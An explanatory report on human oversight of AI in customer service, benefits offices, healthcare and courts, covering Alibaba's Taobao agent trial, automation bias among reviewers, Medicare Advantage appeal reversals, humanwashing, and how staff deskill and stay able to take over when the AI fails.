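When a customer insists on a human check, the person who reviews her case may miss the mistake, or notice it and do little about it. Some of the best field evidence on this comes from a randomised trial that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on Taobao, its main shopping platform. In the trial, which Wang and colleagues analysed, an AI agent answered customers itself while a worker stood by to take over.

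### The Alibaba experiment

The trial covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. For the first two weeks of August, the workers answered every chat themselves. From 15 August, a random group of 302 also supervised the AI agent, while the other 345 carried on as before. The agent took only standard problems that Alibaba had classed as suitable for it, many of them about payments. These problems made up about 6% of all chats. The worker could step in at any time. Two monitoring programs could also hand the chat over to the worker, one when the customer's request went beyond what the agent could do and the other when the customer showed signs of frustration.

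On these standard problems, chats were 16.8% shorter for workers with the agent, but customers rated those chats 0.412 points lower out of five. Customers contacted Taobao again about the same problem about as often, although an hour-by-hour analysis found a rise of 2.5 percentage points. The chats that workers with the agent still handled alone were 1.8% shorter and rated 0.091 points higher, apparently because these workers switched to other customers less often.

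The researchers then matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that a worker had handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Rating out of five | Repeat contact within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software passed on a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software passed on a frustrated customer | 9% | 40.8% longer | Down 0.928 | Up 6 points |
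| Worker stepped in before the software did | 12% | 9.5% longer | Down 0.524 | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| Agent finished alone | 35% | 64.6% shorter | Down 0.858 | No clear change |

The changes in length come from a logarithmic regression, whose coefficients differ from ordinary percentages when a change is large. Converted to percentages, the chats with frustrated customers took about 50% longer, and the chats the agent finished alone were about 48% shorter.

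Human help worked for the most common kind of failure, in which the agent couldn't solve the problem. These customers spent longer in the chat, but they ended up as satisfied as if a person had answered first and were no more likely to come back for more help. Results were much worse for frustrated customers. But most of the overall fall in ratings came from chats that no person took over. Customers came back no more often after those chats, so the agent seems to have solved as many problems as a worker would have. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the agent communicated.

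### Why late takeovers went badly

The frustration monitor usually reacted late in the conversation, when the customer was already annoyed. Handovers for technical reasons and those that workers started came much earlier.

Workers also put less effort into late takeovers. They sent frustrated customers an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 in the other two kinds of takeover. They replied a little more slowly, and took the initiative in 44% of these chats, compared with about 57% of the others. They showed as much empathy as usual. Wang and colleagues think the workers believed these conversations could not be saved. Pay may also have contributed, since workers earned a quality bonus on ordinary chats, but their pay for chats in the agent's category seems to have depended only on how many they completed.

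One fewer message can't explain the loss of nearly a whole rating point, but the comparison probably exaggerates the damage. The researchers chose the agent's chats because the customer later became frustrated, then matched each with a chat that had started in a similar mood. Some of the frustrated customers would have lost patience with a human as well. The estimate also rests on only 446 ratings, because most customers didn't leave one. Workers who stepped in early got better results, but they may have chosen the chats they thought they could rescue.

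Alibaba could make its software hand over chats at the first sign of annoyance, but workers would then take over many that the software would have finished. Alibaba could also assign some workers only to supervise. They would probably notice trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with angry customers and gradually lose touch with ordinary service work.

No customer chose to be transferred, so the trial tested escalation, not opt-outs. A customer who asks for a person at the start avoids the failed conversation with the agent, and her experience would probably be closer to that of customers whose workers had no agent. Their chats took longer and got better ratings. But those customers hadn't asked for a person either, and people who do ask may have harder problems. A request in the middle of a chat may be the most useful signal for a transfer, since customers know they are losing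 patience before software can detect it.

The agent was built on a 2024 model, and an agent built on a current model would hand over fewer chats. The way workers treat a customer who is already angry has probably changed less.

### What oversight rules assume

A worker who takes over a chat can ask the customer what went wrong, but an official who reviews software's decisions often has only the file and the recommendation. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". All of them rely on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green argues that most research shows people can't do this reliably.

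Automation bias is one reason a person who takes over may not put things right. It can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the software raised no alert (an error of omission). Green gives the example of police in London who believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were.

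A person who overrules the software doesn't necessarily make a better decision. In several parts of the United States, judges have often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. They have also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Regulators sometimes treat frequent overrides as a sign that oversight is genuine, but Green argues that an algorithm's owner should repair it or stop using it if it needs many overrides.

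He also points out that it is contradictory for an agency to buy software because it predicts better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to judge the software's predictions, which is harder than making their own. Training can reduce automation bias but not remove it.

Some of Green's evidence is encouraging. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the mistakes made by the county's risk-scoring tool. Much of the other research he cites also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a judge can't check when making the decision. An official reviewing a benefits file can check whether the recorded wage matches the payslip. The argument is therefore strongest for risk scores and weaker for decisions about facts the reviewer can verify.

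### Do reviewers correct the machine?

Older experiments show how strong automation bias can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20% on mammograms with a wrong suggestion, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. Real screening software should be wrong far less often, so the overall loss of accuracy in a clinic would be much smaller. But the drop suggests that many radiologists stopped looking carefully once they trusted the product.

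Recent experiments give more mixed results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The key question was whether the figure was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI, the pathologists switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, a net increase of nine wrong answers. A more accurate AI would have produced more corrections and fewer new mistakes, but making their own estimates first didn't prevent the pathologists from being misled.

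Reviewers did better in an experiment on default judgments, which courts issue against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps reviewers check whether a creditor's documents meet each legal requirement, with citations. Reviewers who used it were about 6% more accurate and took over 25% less time. They could check the citations, whereas a pathologist who sees only a percentage must either trust it or start again.

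In hiring, people corrected some of the software's bias but not all of it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored recruiters' choices for gender fairness, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699. After recruiters reviewed them, the score was 0.791, compared with 0.813 when recruiters searched for candidates themselves. The fairest choices came when recruiters looked at the AI's suggestions and then continued searching on their own.

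Judges don't simply approve what software recommends. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cites a 2019 laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Several more recent studies found that people often overrode AI recommendations.

These studies mostly compare people who have AI advice with people who don't. A company deciding whether to add a reviewer needs to compare the AI with a reviewer to the AI alone. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. Agarwal and colleagues also found that adding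 a person made the results worse for statements on which their fact-checking AI was confident.

When software only flags possible errors, the results still depend heavily on how well staff correct them. Chohlas-Wood varied both steps in the food benefits simulation. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, ordinary reviews combined with AI flags brought 25 states and territories to the target error rate. When the AI still flagged 80% but reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors it flagged, the number was 24. An agency could easily lose the gains from better software by rushing its reviewers.

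### What happens on appeal

Reviewers are more likely to find an error on appeal, because the affected person has objected and often sent new documents. The largest set of figures on appeals comes from Medicare Advantage, a group of private insurance plans. These plans cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US public health scheme for older and disabled people. Doctors often need the insurer's approval, known as prior authorization, before it will pay for a treatment.

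According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the refusals. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

People appealed about 470,000 refusals and won some 380,000 of those appeals, while about 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the unchallenged refusals were probably wrong much less often. But if only one in ten was wrong, that would be about 360,000 mistakes, almost as many as the appeals corrected.

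Newer figures cover 2025 but leave out how many people appealed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The sample is smaller and the reporting rules are different, so any difference from the 2024 figures may not be a real change.

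An appeal can succeed because the reviewer has new information, even if the first reviewer was careful. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor sent in later. The patient may still have gone without treatment in the meantime.

Insurers use AI in reviewing requests, but it did not make all of these refusals, and the published figures don't separate its decisions from those of staff. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or refused using AI. Until plans report this, the data show how often a second review changes a decision, but not how often AI gets it wrong.

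The most striking example is nursing care after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the inspector general of the US health department, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the study refused 12% of them. Patients appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of the time. The contractor naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth Group, handled half of all the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed refusals. Reviewers who could change the result usually did. Their decisions also gave the insurers good evidence that something was wrong with the first review, and the inspector general recommended that Medicare's administrators act on that evidence.

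Other services have much lower reversal rates on appeal. For the same month, ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* gives rates of 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. Insurers had refused more than half of the requests for each.

### Who takes the blame

Even when a reviewer has no realistic chance of catching an error, the file records that they approved the decision. If the decision turns out to be wrong, the people who chose the software can blame the reviewer.

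Green's main example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the software blamed the officers for not investigating properly. The police chief agreed, telling a television interviewer that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have done more, but he argues that the chief and the companies bear more of the responsibility because they decided that police would rely on the system.

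The officers had some control, because the match was plainly wrong and they could have looked for other evidence. An official who approves the suspension of the Belfast mother's Child Benefit has far less control, because the file contains no sign of a mistake. Blaming that official would be unfair and would also leave the faulty matching rule in place for the next claimant.

Organisations can benefit from this arrangement even before anything goes wrong. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, and answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" for staff. When nobody has shown that the human affects the result, Wilson and colleagues call this sort of reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

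Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, describes social media moderators in a similar position. Software decides which posts look suspicious and removes some of them without asking anyone. The moderators see the other suspicious posts and have to tick boxes that match the company's policy. The company expects them to take responsibility for the outcome, but they can't change the policy or see the posts the software missed.

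A fair way to divide the blame is to ask whether a careful person with the same file, time and powers would have caught the error. If so, the reviewer shares responsibility, and otherwise it lies with whoever set those limits.

### What a reviewer needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four requirements for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when they should, control over their own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. In a service with a queue, this means giving staff authority, information and time, and not punishing them for disagreeing with the software.

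Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds for each. Many participants tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades and on questions where they expected the AI to be weak.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related problem called approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to them. More time doesn't eliminate automation bias, though. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave up correct answers in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, although the pressure seemed to make their mistakes larger.

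Reviewers need information about the case more than an account of how the software works. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a deliberately biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the image had influenced the AI did not significantly protect them. Green found more generally that explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Citations helped in the default judgment experiment because they led reviewers back to the creditor's documents. On appeal, reviewers often get documents that the first decision-maker never had.

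It may also help to let reviewers form their own view before they see the software's recommendation. Green lists this among the more promising ideas, although the pathologists' results suggest that it offers only partial protection. A service can go further and withhold the recommendation entirely in some cases.

The evidence that authority helps staff put things right comes mostly from comparing real services. Alibaba's workers could take over a chat and finish it themselves, and they fully made up for the AI agent's technical failures. Insurers' appeal staff can reverse a refusal, and usually do. In Michigan, the staff who answered calls about fraud debts could not even transfer the caller, so it made no difference how well they understood the problem.

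The last condition is that reviewers can override the software without penalty or extra work. The evidence for this is thinner and comes from cases, not experiments. Doctors at the hospital that confused a patient's records with her dog's were afraid to overrule the system, and Michigan's consultants wanted examiners to get a manager's approval before overriding the software. Some agencies already require a written justification for each override, and Green wants researchers to test whether this helps. It might stop careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the software easier than overriding it. Requiring a short reason either way would remove that difference.

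Rules can also give an organisation a stronger reason to correct its mistakes. In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. This doesn't happen in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, or in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In 2025, insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans and 43% in marketplace plans. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers review their own refusals more carefully. The three groups of patients differ in age, health and the treatments they need, so the rule may explain only part of the gap.

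Green doesn't think better working conditions for reviewers would be enough. He wants an agency to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, with evidence that the human oversight it proposes works, and to get public approval before it starts. This would slow adoption, even of tools that do more good than harm. But the evidence needn't be expensive. Before launch, an agency could give its reviewers a batch of old cases with known answers, some with a wrong recommendation from the software, and count how many errors they corrected and how many correct recommendations they wrongly changed.

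## How do staff stay able to take over?

Staff tested before launch have recently done the whole job themselves. A year later they may do worse, because the software now does the work they used to practise on. Researchers call this loss of ability through lack of practice deskilling. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how automation removes the routine work that keeps operators competent, and then depends on those operators in an emergency.

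A service can weaken its human fallback in this way without dismissing anyone. If the AI breaks down in the call centre with 26 advisers behind it, they can handle 260 of the 600 contacts an hour, provided they still need six minutes for an ordinary question. If they have half forgotten the answers and need eight minutes, they can handle only 195.

### Colonoscopy without the software

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from bowel examinations in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers four centres that introduced software in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare the same doctors' performance without it before and after its introduction. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000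 colonoscopies.

The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648 examinations on days when the software was off, and in 25.3% on days when it was on. A manager who compared only the last two figures would conclude that the software helped, although the rate with it on was no higher than before it arrived.

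Because the study was observational, it can't show that the software caused the decline. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which could partly be chance, since unusually high figures tend to be followed by lower ones.

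Even if the software was responsible, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have looked less carefully instead. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less focused and less motivated without it. A reminder might fix that without the retraining a lost skill needs. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they saw the whole bowel lining. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. A correction has since restored a variable missing from the analysis, according to Bauer (2026) in *The Institutional Window*.

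A later trial in Norway found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a less established measure. The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and 27.2% after giving it up. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and fell back to 36.3% without it. Their remaining gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors.

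The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the software has gone. A service whose AI breaks down for an afternoon is closer to the Polish case, because its staff expect the software to come back. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. And the trial was too small to rule out a fall in this group from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

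Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without the software held steady, although their skills can change over three years for many other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. So deskilling is a plausible risk that a service should check for in its own staff, but nobody has yet shown how large it is.

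### What practice costs a firm

Keeping staff in practice usually makes a service a little worse in the short term. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI does a job better than its worker but sometimes fails, leaving her to do it alone. The firm chooses how much to involve her while the AI is working. Involving her lowers the firm's output but builds her skill, which fades if she is left out.

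Suppose the AI gets 90 cases in 100 right and the worker gets 60. Involving her fully in the AI's cases keeps her in practice but moves the result a fifth of the way towards her own score, to 84. If the AI works nine-tenths of the time, the firm loses 5.4 correct cases per 100 overall. Suppose also that a year without practice would cut her score from 60 to 45. If the AI fails on a tenth of next year's cases, the practice adds 15 correct cases per 100 of those, or 1.5 per 100 overall. This is less than the 5.4 lost, so the firm would let her skill decline. If involving her moved the result only a twentieth of the way, the loss would be 1.35 per 100 and the practice might just be worthwhile.

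In the model, the firm picks a target level of skill and gives each worker only as much practice as she needs to reach it. The weakest workers get the most, and the best get none until their skill falls to the target. This gives the firm adequate cover at the lowest cost. The model assumes that the AI is as likely to fail on an easy case as on a hard one. If the fallback mostly received difficult cases, this would be a poor way to staff it.

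When workers can change jobs, the firm has another reason to offer practice, because people prefer employers who teach them something. This favours the more skilled workers, whose extra skill is worth the most elsewhere. But a worker who leaves takes the skill with her. Singh and colleagues prove that if workers don't care much about what a job teaches them, the firm invests less in their skills than it would if nobody could leave. This probably applies to a call centre with high turnover and little interest in its advisers' careers.

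### How much practice is enough?

The same model gives the share of work in which people must take part to keep their skill from falling. Let g be the rate at which skill fades when the AI does the work alone, f the rate at which people learn, and p the AI's failure rate. If people are involved in a share h of the work, they lose skill in proportion to g × (1 − h). They gain it in proportion to f × p × h, because in this model involvement teaches them something only when the AI fails. Skill stays level when the two are equal:

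f × p × h = g × (1 − h), or h = g / (f × p + g)

With g = 0.05 and f = 0.5, people must be involved in 50% of the work if the AI fails 10% of the time, and in 83% if it fails 2% of the time. People must therefore be more involved when the AI is more reliable to keep the same skill. Bauer, who uses the same formula, calls this the reliability paradox. Using rough estimates for radiology, he calculates that radiologists would have to stay involved in 92% of cases. The AI would save them very little reading.

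This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. Someone who carefully checks a correct answer may learn from that too. Bauer adds this possibility by letting a correct answer teach a fraction k as much as a failure does:

h = g / (f × (k + p × (1 − k)) + g)

With the same rates of learning and forgetting, the required share of work becomes:

| What a correct answer teaches, compared with a failure | AI fails 10% of the time | AI fails 2% of the time |
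|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 83% |
| A tenth as much | 34% | 46% |
| Half as much | 15% | 16% |
| As much | 9% | 9% |

The paradox disappears completely only if staff learn as much from a correct answer as from a failure (k = 1), but it hardly matters once k reaches a half. Bauer thinks k is close to zero, citing the experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the software gave them a wrong suggestion. That experiment shows that people judge badly when shown a wrong answer, but it doesn't measure what they learn from checking right ones, so k could be much higher.

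A service can also switch its AI off for some cases and have staff solve them alone, rather than wait for the AI to fail. Staff might learn as much from each of these cases as from a failure. If so, the last row would apply, and staff would need to do only about a tenth of the work by hand.

### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Some services use a second piece of software to check work for errors, and expect staff to do the checking if it breaks down. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation in this position. Staff help with the checking even while the checking software works, but their skill fades without practice or training, both of which cost money. The better the software, the fewer extra errors a skilled person catches alongside it, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice.

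In one simulation, the organisation bears the full harm of every error and chooses whatever minimises the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors. Under these conditions, the checker works for a long time and then breaks down.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
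| Poorest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middling | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Untrained people would catch about 13%, so staff who have worked with the best checker do not do much better than beginners when it fails. They recover most of the difference within ten periods because the organisation starts retraining them at once.

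Even over a long run that includes breakdowns, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the poorest. This calculation assumes that errors are no more common during a breakdown, but whatever disables the checker, such as a change in the rules, may also cause more of them. Gan and Gan also calculate the cost of requiring that staff always be able to catch at least half the errors without the checker. This would add about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker and nothing to those of the other two.

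The result is worse when other people suffer most of the harm. An organisation that uses the middling checker and bears only 30% of the harm keeps so little skill among its staff that they catch 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. A benefits office whose mistakes mostly hurt claimants is in a similar position.

If managers retrain staff only after the software fails, staff keep losing skill until the training takes effect. Suppose the job requires a skill level of 1, staff lose 10% of their skill each month, and training takes four months to have any effect. Staff who start at 1 fall to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.73 before the training helps. To stay at or above 1, they must start at about 1.37 (1 ÷ 0.9³).

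The same arithmetic works for staff numbers if people leave and new recruits take months to train. If a call centre needs 68 competent advisers and loses a tenth of its advisers each month, it must have 94 when the AI fails to still have 68 in the fourth month. Few AI failures last that long, but a supplier could go out of business or a regulator could order a service to stop using the software. Recruits already in training reduce the number it needs.

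A service can also get by with less skill if it is more cautious during the breakdown. In the simulation, staff normally flag 5% of correct work by mistake. If the organisation accepts 20%, the staff with the best checker catch 50.6% of errors when the checker fails, instead of 21.5%. They have to send back or hold up more good work, which is reasonable for a few days.

### Rules for pilots and reactor operators

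Aviation and nuclear power have dealt with this problem for decades, and their regulators set minimum amounts of practice. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

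The amount of practice staff get can be hard to measure. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often because it had seen an increase in handling errors. Three years later, a government auditor found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so. Gan and Gan cite evidence that this practice matters. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precise approach by hand. Another study found that pilots who relied on automation kept their aircraft-control skills better than the mental skills that manual flying needs. That finding is relevant to benefits officials, whose work relies almost entirely on mental skills.

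The EU's AI Act will require competent overseers but doesn't specify how they should stay competent once the AI does the routine work. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three parts of the reactor rules. Reviewers would check a minimum number of cases without software, take a regular test on cases with known answers, and work under supervision for a while if they fell below the minimum. Where real errors are too rare to test people on, the organisation could plant some.

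Such a test has to be fairly large. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases that contain an error and 100 that don't would be enough to tell whether a reviewer was far below the required standard, but not to detect a decline as small as the one in a single period of the simulation. A small team could pool its results, which would show whether the team as a whole was getting worse but not which member needed help.

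### What a call centre or benefits office could afford

One proposed test is whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under pressure, starting this week. In the main example, a chemical plant, managers would decide in advance which warning signs should make staff switch the AI off, and would give the operator at the controls the authority to do it. In a drill, they would time how long the crew took to bring the plant under stable manual control and count the errors made without AI. When the AI came back, it would at first only give advice, so that staff could compare its suggestions with their own decisions.

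The call centre would fail this test on the first morning, however skilled its 26 advisers are, unless it could borrow 42 trained people from other departments for three days. Those people could stay in practice under a version of the reactor rule, each working seven eight-hour shifts a quarter. That is about a tenth of full-time work, so together they would do the work of four or five advisers, and the centre could employ that many fewer regular staff. The main drawback would be the disruption to the other departments. A smaller company with no such departments could still test one team for an afternoon, to learn at least whether its advisers can find answers without the software.

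A benefits office could probably survive the 72 hours more easily, because much of its work can wait. It could keep paying existing claimants, postpone any decision to stop a payment, and put its staff on urgent new claims. If HMRC's travel-data matching had been down for three days, no family would have lost its Child Benefit as a result. The office would still need people who knew the rules well enough to handle emergencies, such as a claimant with no money for food.

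Routine practice slows a service much less than a three-day drill. Where AI assists advisers, the office or call centre could switch it off for half a day every fortnight. If the assistant lets them resolve 15% more issues an hour, as in the customer support study, they would get through about 13% less work during that half-day, which is less than 1% of their output over the fortnight. Staff would also find out which answers they no longer know.

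Where the AI answers customers itself, staff already get practice from customers who opt out and ask for a person. Staff who see only the AI's failures get plenty of hard cases but forget how to handle ordinary ones, which make up most of the queue when the AI breaks down. In the example where a fifth of the AI's potential customers ask for a person, those ordinary contacts take up 28% of the advisers' working time, about three times the share in the most favourable row of the table. Hiring nine extra advisers to honour opt-outs therefore also keeps the centre's staff ready for a breakdown. If too few customers opt out, the centre could send some ordinary contacts straight to a person at quiet times.

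In a benefits office, the random checks that measure the software's error rate can also keep staff in practice, if officials decide each sampled case before they see the software's answer. This takes longer than reviewing a recommendation, but the office needs the sample anyway. Planting errors for staff to catch takes more work, since someone has to prepare realistic cases and make sure that no false decision reaches a real claimant. It is worthwhile mainly for staff who check decisions to stop payments, where a missed error does the most harm.

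Neither service could keep people involved in 83% of its cases and still gain much from the AI. If practice without the software taught staff very little, the service would have to leave more decisions to people or accept that its fallback would get weaker. It can check whether practice helps by testing the same staff every few months and comparing those who practised a lot with those who practised little.
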